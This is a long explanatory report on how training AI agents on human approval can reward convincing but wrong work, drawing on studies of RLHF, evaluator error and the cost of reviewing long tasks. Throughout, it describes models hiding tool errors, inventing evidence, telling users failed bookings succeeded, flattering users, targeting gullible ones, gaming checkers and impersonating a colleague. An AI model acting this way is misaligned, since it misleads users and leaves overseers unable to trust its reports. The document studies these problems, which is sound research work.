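Wen and colleagues chose this proxy after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The proxy thus imitated the evaluators well, including their habit of not testing difficult inputs. A program that works on short lists but breaks on long ones could pass both the proxy and the evaluators' tests.

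A model that exploits flaws in an automatic reward without also fooling people does limited harm, because people will reject the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes a case in which a language model graded the answers during training. By the end, 94% of the outputs were just the words "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted but no human evaluator would have.

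The problem is worse when the proxy shares a weakness with people. If evaluators fall for confident arguments, a reward model trained on their verdicts may score confident arguments highly, and training will then produce more of them. Misleading both is harder than exploiting a flaw in the proxy alone, because human verdicts are not given to the model during training. Wen and colleagues report that training did mislead evaluators in their experiments, on tasks that the evaluators judged in minutes.

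### How approval can rise while correctness stays the same

One common training method has a model attempt the same task several times, then makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely. Suppose an agent attempts the billing migration four times. The engineer approves the correct attempt and another that has the wrong divisor but passes the tests. She rejects the other two, which have obvious faults. Training then reinforces both approved attempts equally. Over many tasks, this can make obvious faults rarer without removing the hidden ones, even if the model has no intention to mislead.

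Let *c* be the share of work that is correct, *t* the share of correct work that evaluators approve, and *f* the false approval rate. The overall approval rate is

*A* = *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

This is the first section's formula for a measured success rate, with *t* in place of 1 − *r*. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before training | Mistakes become more convincing | Work becomes more correct |
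|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work, *c* | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Correct work approved, *t* | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty work approved, *f* | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Overall approval, *A* | 65% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Share of approved work that is faulty | 31% | 42% | 13% |
| Reward for being correct, *t* − *f* | 50 points | 25 points | 50 points |

A developer who looks only at approval would see the same 12.5-point improvement in the last two columns. But in one of them the model is no better at the task, and a user who relies on approved work is worse off than before.

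The last row shows how much more often evaluators approve correct work than faulty work, which is the average gain in approval the model gets from doing a task right. This gain halves when the false approval rate rises from 40% to 65%. Raising the share of correct work by one percentage point then adds only a quarter of a point to overall approval, down from half a point. Raising the false approval rate by one point still adds half a point, because half of the work is still faulty. So as mistakes become more convincing, making them even more convincing becomes more rewarding relative to getting more work right.

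Besides the formula, the change that training produces depends on which changes are easy for the model to make and whether evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern the model can exploit.

### Evaluators who see only part of the run

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. Each run has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the evaluator expects the run to be worth given what she saw. If the apparent value is higher than the true value, the difference is an overestimate, and if it is lower, the difference is an underestimate. Below, both are averaged over an agent's runs.

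Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong, both relative to a reference agent. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the agent's work more, and the work appears more valuable. An example would be an agent that edits a failing test so that its work looks finished. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the agent's work less, but the work's true value is lower. An example would be an agent that spends most of its time producing evidence that nobody needs.

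They prove that if the agent that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly the best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best to her, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof rests on an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The agent that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best agent, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the agent that looks best must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

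The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator, and that her chance of preferring one run to another depends on how much better she expects it to be. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons, treats her as if she had seen everything, and finds the agent with the highest apparent value. In practice, training is less thorough and evaluators are less consistent. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the agent that looks best will differ from the one that is best.

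In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses more (1 point here). If the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation.

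The table compares two situations. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing successfully, and the evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the second, the chances are 10% and 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50%, 50%) | Apparent value (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Apparent value (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
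| Tries CUDA and shows any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |

In the first situation, a hidden failure is worth −5 points, 1 for the drivers and −6 for the failure and the penalty. The evaluator considers it equally likely that the agent stopped, which would be worth 1, so she values the run at the average, −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4. She therefore prefers the hidden failure by two points even though it is actually one point worse, and training produces an agent that hides errors.

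If the evaluator were more suspicious, and thought there was more than a five in six chance that the agent had hidden a failure, she would value the silent log at less than −4. The better choice, showing the error, would then also look best to her. But suspicion can cause overjustification. In the second situation, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. If it did, though, the evaluator would suspect it of hiding a failure, so training favours an agent that makes a bad attempt where she can see it.

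If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, the work's apparent value would, on average, equal its true value, and the problem would disappear. In the first situation, an evaluator who knew that the agent always hid errors would treat each silent log as a failure.

Lang and colleagues also simulated training that accounted for what the evaluator couldn't see, assuming that her beliefs were known. This training found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The agent in the first situation still hid errors. When CUDA installed successfully, the log looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices could never show that she minded the suppression.

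### When evaluators make random errors

Christiano and colleagues assumed that their evaluators answered at random 10% of the time. A model can't exploit random errors like these. If evaluators approved 40% of faulty work at random, no change that left the work faulty would raise that rate, and the model could gain approval only by being right more often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast a model would then learn. They studied automatic checkers, but the mathematics is the same for a person who errs at random. In a simplified model of training, the share of correct work rises at a speed of

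η × (*t* − *f*) / σ × *c*²(1 − *c*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as evaluators approve correct work more often than faulty work, *t* − *f* is positive and the model improves, however slowly. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse. In code-generation experiments with artificial errors, the change came at zero, as predicted.

Real training can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that random error rates of up to 20% lowered a model's score on short Python tasks by about one point or less, though their confidence intervals include larger drops. The tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

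Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with several decimal numbers, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models did mostly correct arithmetic and added the word, but stopped improving too early because they already received full reward. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output. One reported −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

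The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the model learned to produce more of the kind the checker accepted. The results depended on how often the model already used the word and how much reward it gained by doing so. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another format.

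Human errors seem to follow patterns too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught the missing refunds far more often than the wrong comparison of class times. A model could get more faulty work approved by making fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second, even if its writing became no more persuasive. Reviewers of long runs also tend to leave the same places unchecked. For example, most engineers reviewing the billing migration would test a few invoices but not look in the scheduler.

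### When being right is the easier way to gain approval

Training a model on rewards from a checker that makes the same mistakes every time does not always make those mistakes worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per task) or a stricter set (about a hundred per task). The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but on new tasks the models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse than those trained with the stricter set, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse.

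About half of the false approvals that Zhang audited in the main experiment were for code with real bugs. But the share of false approvals didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts at particular tasks and showed no sign of a general trick like adding "python". Learning to program properly may simply have been more useful than learning such a trick. Zhang tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over 400 training steps, and doesn't claim that the result holds for larger models or longer training.

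Long tasks make this favourable outcome less likely. OpenAI estimated a 35% success rate for four-to-eight-hour research tasks. At that rate, raising the share of wrong work that gets approved by one percentage point would add 0.65 points to overall approval. Raising the share of work that is correct by one point would add only 0.5 points, using the invented starting values from earlier. The agent also has to make many sound decisions over hours to get the work right, but it can leave an awkward result out of its final report in a single step.

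If the agent never completes a task correctly, training has no correct attempt to reinforce. In Rad and colleagues' model, *c* is then zero and learning stops. But if evaluators' errors follow a pattern, training can still reinforce the faulty attempts they accept, because all of the reward comes from false approvals.

Better models would succeed more often, so less faulty work could earn reward, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic checker, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Assuming it approved 90% of correct answers from both models, the advantage in approval rate from being correct would fall from 58 percentage points to 7. Human evaluators may not follow the same pattern, but a better agent doesn't by itself make approval a safer training signal.

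### When the verdict comes after the consequences

The argument is also weaker if evaluators judge the work after seeing its results. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary feedback depends on people's predictions of outcomes, which a model's answer can distort. In their method, evaluators see a plausible simulated outcome before they give feedback. Their theoretical analysis suggests that this reduces the model's incentive to mislead, even if the model itself generates the simulation. Models trained this way did consistently better than the alternatives on three existing benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

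The engineer could wait to judge the billing migration until customers had received July's invoices. A complaint about a wrong amount would then lower the reward for work she might have approved in September. But July is ten months away, and training needs many verdicts. By then, other people may have changed the code, so somebody would have to trace the wrong amount back to the agent's work. The missing reminders may never lead to a complaint, because few customers will ask why they weren't reminded to pay.

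Simulation removes the wait, but it has to include the circumstances in which the fault matters. A simulation based on September's customers would miss the wrong divisor, just as the engineer's own check did.

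## Does training on human feedback make models more convincing but no more correct?

In the main experiment on this question, training on human feedback made models more convincing but hardly more correct. People approved 30% to 47% of the models' wrong answers before training and 48% to 70% after, depending on the setup. But three other researchers later found that in one of the two tasks, the model had usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Evidence from a commercial chatbot and from tests with simulated users gives further reason for concern, though none of this work involved multi-hour runs.

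### The tasks, rewards and evaluators

Wen and colleagues presented their experiments at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even when the paper first appeared in 2024. The work people judged was also short, and they had three minutes for an answer to a reading question and ten minutes for a program.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems.

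After both models had learned by imitating examples, Wen and colleagues trained them with proxy rewards. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, together with the arguments for those answers. The *general* one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write prompts and compare two models' replies. For the programming task, the proxy reward came from the two simplest tests.

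Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage, but it would take about 15 minutes to read and they had three, so they had to search it or rely on the model's argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and could run each one on their own inputs. The researchers had hired more people for both groups but dropped those who were inaccurate or careless in a trial phase. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts.

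Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each dataset. In all three setups, correctness barely changed, while the evaluators' verdicts changed a lot.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluator error before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluator error after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
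| False approval before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Using the same questions avoids a distortion, because a model that improves may be left with mistakes on harder questions, where people find errors more difficult to spot anyway. It also makes the sample small, at around 100 questions per setup. If each output received one verdict, the increases would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is still too small a margin for chance to explain the increases.

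In one setup, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin. The scoring may have contributed. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted 50% as a rejection, so someone who couldn't decide about a correct answer was marked wrong.

Training the model also made some evaluators more certain of wrong answers. In the reading task, they more often reported 100% confidence in an incorrect answer. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong verdicts given with 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

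### What made the wrong work convincing

Wen and colleagues read the outputs alongside the evaluators' explanations. Before training, the reading model often made its mistakes easy to spot, for example by starting an argument for answer A and finishing with one for answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but some of the earlier evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later evidence was more plausible. In an answer about funding for open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

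The wrong programs became harder to judge. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one part of the job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, and the trained model's programs tended to pass those, as one would expect from a reward based on simple tests.

In one comparison, both the untrained and the trained model wrote an incorrect program. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to locate. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

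The trained model also made fewer of the slips that programmers look for first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and people pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100. The untrained model's program checked the notes of the previous two people in the queue, and an evaluator saw that this could fail near the front, where there aren't two people ahead. The trained model's program didn't contain that slip and passed all five tests that an evaluator tried, even though it was wrong.

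Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after its training as before. They used the full three minutes for the reading answers in both cases. For the programs, they spent 558 seconds on the trained model's work, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programmers and for more than 70% of the readers in each reading setup, so the results don't come from a few gullible people. However, the programmers used most of their 600 seconds in both conditions, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the extra mistakes they would have caught with an hour.

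A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, so a program had to pass every test to earn any reward. These models became more correct, and false approval rose much less. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated about the programs. In the reading task, where the reward did not depend on the argument, the arguments were generally unconvincing and people more often said they were unsure.

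An automatic detector couldn't make up for the evaluators' mistakes. A probe, which is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to write it. A method that catches deliberately planted deception may therefore miss errors that become persuasive as a side effect of training.

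### A model that hadn't seen the story

The main criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post in the ICLR 2026 programme. They planned to build on the experiments and first reran the reading task with the original code. The trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The released model from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

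Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it wasn't in 86% to 88% of cases. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full story.

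The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around, and the story explains it on page nine of ten. The model had only page one, so it had to guess, and the reward model, without any of the story, could only score how good the explanation sounded. Training could therefore teach the model to argue well for a guess, but not to find the right answer.

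These figures also imply a ceiling on accuracy. If a model can answer 13% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it will get about 57% right:

0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

It might do slightly better by picking up hints from the wording of the answers. But the lack of improvement in correctness under these conditions is very weak evidence about whether RLHF would have improved it.

To test this, Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. The original model, Llama 2, couldn't take in texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the model reason before answering, instead of choosing an answer and then defending it, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

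Chandna and colleagues had made several changes at once, any of which could have contributed to this result, so they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see how much it mattered. They kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the story caused most of the improvement. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing story can't have been enough to cause it. Either the older model or the original instructions must have contributed. They didn't test these two separately, partly because each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

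Reward hacking was absent in the ablation even though the information was still missing, so Chandna and colleagues go too far when they write that the reward hacking in this setup was entirely due to the missing information. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the claim they were testing. It leaves out a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance, though that model would also be more convincing without being more correct. They didn't repeat the human study for the ablation, so we don't know whether its arguments would have persuaded people.

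They also didn't rerun the programming training or the training with the task-specific reward, though that reward model wasn't given the story either. They checked the code for the programming training and found that it cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model might learn to write dense code to stay within that limit, which would make its programs harder to read for a reason that has little to do with human approval.

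Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward models' information by design, because they wanted a reward with the same weakness as a person who can't check a long article in a few minutes. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model, although the paper never mentioned it. It is a poorer defence of withholding the story from the model being trained. A developer may have to accept evaluators who can't read everything, but would have no reason to train a model on questions about text it can't see.

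### How much of the result survives

The criticism doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more of the wrong outputs after training. It concerns why the outputs changed, and so whether an ordinary developer should expect the same result. On the reading task, the effect would probably be much weaker if the model could read the text, because it could then also earn reward by answering correctly.

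The programming result is better supported. Its reward came from running the program, so it partly reflected correctness, and most problem descriptions were complete. Also, if the control models, which were trained on every test, worked under the same length limits, those limits can't fully explain why the other models' programs fooled more people. However, the small models in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* learned to program almost as well from a few tests as from many.

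The corrected reading experiment also does not show that training on feedback is safe. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. If training had made these errors harder to spot, users would receive fewer wrong answers but believe a larger share of them.

The original setup only partly resembles a person judging a long agent run without reading the trajectory, and the comparison is an inference, since nobody in these experiments judged such a run. An engineer who reads only the final report of the billing migration is in much the same position as the reward model. She has the request and an argument that the agent fulfilled it, but not the material that would show whether it did. The agent, however, is in a far better position than the reading model was, because it has the old code and can find out how that code handled February.

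The closest equivalent in the reading task would pair a model that has the full story with a reward model that doesn't. Neither group ran that combination. The table shows what Chandna and colleagues ran with Llama 3.1.

| | Model has the full story | Model has only the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model has the full story | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not run |
| Reward model has no story | Not run | Accuracy stayed near chance |

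The result for the empty cell at the bottom left could go either way. A true answer may be easier to defend than a false one, in which case rewarding good arguments would also reward correct answers to some extent. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which training models only to be persuasive helped judges reach correct answers. Those judges couldn't read the whole story, but they had other help, including software that checked quotations against it. An engineer who opens the log wherever a claim looks doubtful has some similar help. If she reads only the report, she has none, and an agent that finds the work difficult could gain more approval by writing a better report than by doing better work.

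### When a company rewarded what users liked

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

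OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

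OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

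This shows that a product can do well on approval while its makers consider it worse, and that an experienced developer can miss the problem before release. OpenAI published no measurements of accuracy, so the case doesn't show that the answers became less accurate. The company had also made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone is unknown.

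People also noticed the problem within two days, which helped limit the harm. Anyone who reads a reply and knows what to look for can see flattery, but an agent that had learned to leave awkward results out of its reports might go unnoticed for far longer.

### Telling users that a failed booking succeeded

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting closer to agent work. A user asks a model for help with a booking, such as a flight. The model tries a booking tool, which returns an error. The user can see only what the model writes, not the tool or the error. Another language model plays the user and gives positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the model on replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

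The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it had never tried the tool, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user might give up on booking. The conversations lasted only two turns, but the lie depended on the rater not seeing what the tools had returned, as a false final report on a long run does.

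Williams and colleagues then used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out training conversations in which it classified the trained model's behaviour as harmful. This stopped the lies about successful bookings. But the model became more likely to talk users out of booking, which was harder to recognise as deception. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

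In another set of conversations, the model played a therapist. The researchers made some of the simulated users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so that they rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Average ratings across all users would reveal very little of this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it.

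If companies trained agents on reviewers' verdicts, the agents could learn to target reviewers in the same way. An engineer who never opens test files, for example, will reveal that habit over weeks of working with an agent. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are usually harder to target, because the model has no information about the person who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

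The evidence has serious limits. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they chose settings in which they expected trouble. In their booking task, the tool failed, so the model couldn't earn a good rating by making the booking. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model usually couldn't find the answer. Because honest work had little chance of being rewarded in either experiment, the results don't show how a model would behave if it could succeed most of the time. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They suspect their training method was too weak for longer conversations.

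Carroll co-wrote both this study and the criticism of Wen and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products that learned from their users. But they question how often models mislead people when trained in the ordinary way on paid annotators' verdicts.

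### When rewarding correctness makes work harder to judge

Kirchner and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, found that rewarding models only for correct results, rather than for human approval, can also make people worse at judging the work. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a written solution was correct.

When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model got better at the problems and wrote longer solutions. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training the text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from before training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

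This result differs from Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which a reward for correctness made evaluators better calibrated about programs. The two results don't conflict, because a reward for correctness encourages neither misleading nor clear writing. Its effect on readers may therefore depend on the task and the length of training.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a reward for being easy to check. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then had to convince the verifier, either with correct solutions in a "helpful" role or with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They next trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process over several rounds.

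The reward calculation starts with the verifier's score. *V* is that score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role, so it is positive when a solution is more convincing than average.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, *V* above zero | *V* | −*V* |
| Incorrect, *V* above zero | −*V* | *V* |
| *V* zero or below | −1 | −1 |

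In the helpful role, a wrong solution costs the model more the more convincing it is. Human approval works the other way round.

By the end of training, the model was considerably better at the problems, and contractors could judge its helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training. It was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this difference a *legibility tax*, the accuracy a developer gives up to get solutions that people can check. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to catch.

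As a stress test, they also trained models only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right. They counted an attack as successful if the model's accuracy fell below 20%. A verifier with a thousandth of the model's computing power remained vulnerable until round 4. One with a hundredth withstood every attack after the initial round, at least within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. So training a model only to be convincing can make it much less correct, but this depends on how good the verifier is and whether it has been trained on attempts to fool it.

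Only two of the studies described here, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Kirchner and colleagues, had people judge a model's work from both before and after training. The longest time limit was ten minutes, and neither study trained an agent that uses tools. To use Kirchner and colleagues' method on multi-hour runs, a developer would need to know which runs were correct. School mathematics comes with an answer key, but for a job like the billing migration, someone would have to judge each training run reliably.

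## How does the cost of evaluation grow with task length?

Training an agent on human verdicts can require thousands of verdicts, and each one can take hours if the task is long. Review time probably grows with task length for most professional work, though a program can check the answers to some week-long jobs in seconds. Two studies put expert review at very roughly a quarter of the time the work takes, but they are too little evidence to show whether that share rises or falls as tasks get longer.

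### Five costs and two tasks

Suppose a university asks an agent for a timetable of 600 exams in which no student has two exams at once and no room is over capacity. Like the billing migration, this job would take a skilled person at least a day. The table compares what an evaluator might have to do for each job.

| Cost | Exam timetable | Billing migration |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Learn the university's rules | Learn the old billing rules, some of them unwritten |
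| Inspecting the outcome | Run a script that finds every clash in seconds | Compare invoices for many customers and months, and look for side effects |
| Reading the trajectory | Unnecessary if the script covers every rule | About five hours, by the earlier estimate |
| Rerunning the work | Unnecessary if the script covers every rule | Minutes to rerun the tests, a day to redo the job |
| Waiting for consequences | Unnecessary if the script covers every rule | Ten months until July's invoices |

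A person would need far longer to make the timetable for 6,000 exams, but a script would still check it quickly. The script would test only the written rules, so it could approve a room without wheelchair access if nobody had listed that requirement. The migration has no comparable quick check, and each additional kind of customer adds invoices to compare.

Understanding a task usually takes longer when it has more requirements, but someone who judges many attempts at the task does most of this work only once. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Writing a detailed marking scheme for each paper with one of its original authors took an expert several full days, but the scheme could then be reused for every attempt at that paper.

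The effort of reading a trajectory depends on how many steps the agent took, which may have little to do with how long the task is. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Mitchell and colleagues also write that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

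That agent made only two changes outside its own records, the new account name and the misdirected message. A list of those changes would have revealed the problem without the 81 turns of waiting. The effort needed to inspect an outcome therefore depends more on how many things the agent changed than on how long it worked. But such a list has to be produced, and Wang and colleagues note that the software around an agent often doesn't record which outside changes the agent has already made.

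Rerunning finished code can be quick even when writing it took a long time. Starace and colleagues reran each agent's code on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes to run on average, although the tasks take experts days. Checking the work by redoing the whole task would take as long as the task itself.

How long a fault takes to show depends on when it starts to affect results. A fault in a ten-minute change to the February rule could also go unnoticed for months.

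Evaluation is only part of the time people spend using an agent. *Joules-to-GDP* measures the time an expert needs with AI assistance, which includes setup, prompting, monitoring, corrections and waiting for output as well as review.

### Ten thousand verdicts

In an invented example, a developer wants 10,000 human verdicts, and each verdict takes a quarter as long as the task. The last column assumes a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year.

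| Task length | Time per verdict | Time for 10,000 verdicts | Reviewers working for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 250 hours | 0.125 |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 20,000 hours | 10 |
| 40 hours | 10 hours | 100,000 hours | 50 |

The totals grow in proportion to task length only because checking takes a quarter as long as the task at every length. They would barely grow if evaluators could check every task as quickly as the exam timetable, and they would be four times as large if evaluators had to redo the work.

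The number of verdicts needed also depends on their purpose. A researcher who wants to know an agent's success rate to within about five percentage points needs to review around 400 runs, which takes 800 hours for eight-hour tasks. Training may require far more verdicts. A company that depends on each piece of work can't review only a sample, because an accurate success rate doesn't show which runs are faulty.

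A developer may also want more than one verdict per run. Chen and colleagues find that researchers have turned to judging the individual steps of long runs, in both training and evaluation. Judging every step of 10,000 runs of 240 steps each would take 2.4 million verdicts, more than people could give at a reasonable cost.

### Why the same care produces worse approvals

Approvals can be less trustworthy for longer runs, even if reviewers check every step just as carefully. Suppose each step contains a fault with probability *e*, and a reviewer catches each fault with probability *d*. She rejects a run if she catches any fault.

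A run of *n* steps contains no faults with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

She accepts a run if no step contains a fault that she catches. The chance that a given step contains such a fault is *ed*, so she accepts with probability

(1 − *ed*)^*n*.

She accepts every faultless run, because the example allows no false alarms. The share of accepted runs that are faulty is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n* / (1 − *ed*)^*n*.

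With a 1% chance of a fault at each step and a reviewer who catches 60% of faults, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Runs without a fault | Runs she accepts | Accepted runs that are faulty | Faulty runs that she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 4% | 39% |
| 100 | 37% | 55% | 33% | 29% |
| 300 | 5% | 16% | 70% | 12% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Her false approval rate falls from 39% to 12% because longer runs tend to contain more faults, so she is more likely to catch at least one and reject the run. But hardly any 300-step runs are correct, and most of the few she accepts are faulty. A study that reported only the false approval rate would make her look better on long tasks, even though her approvals are much less useful there.

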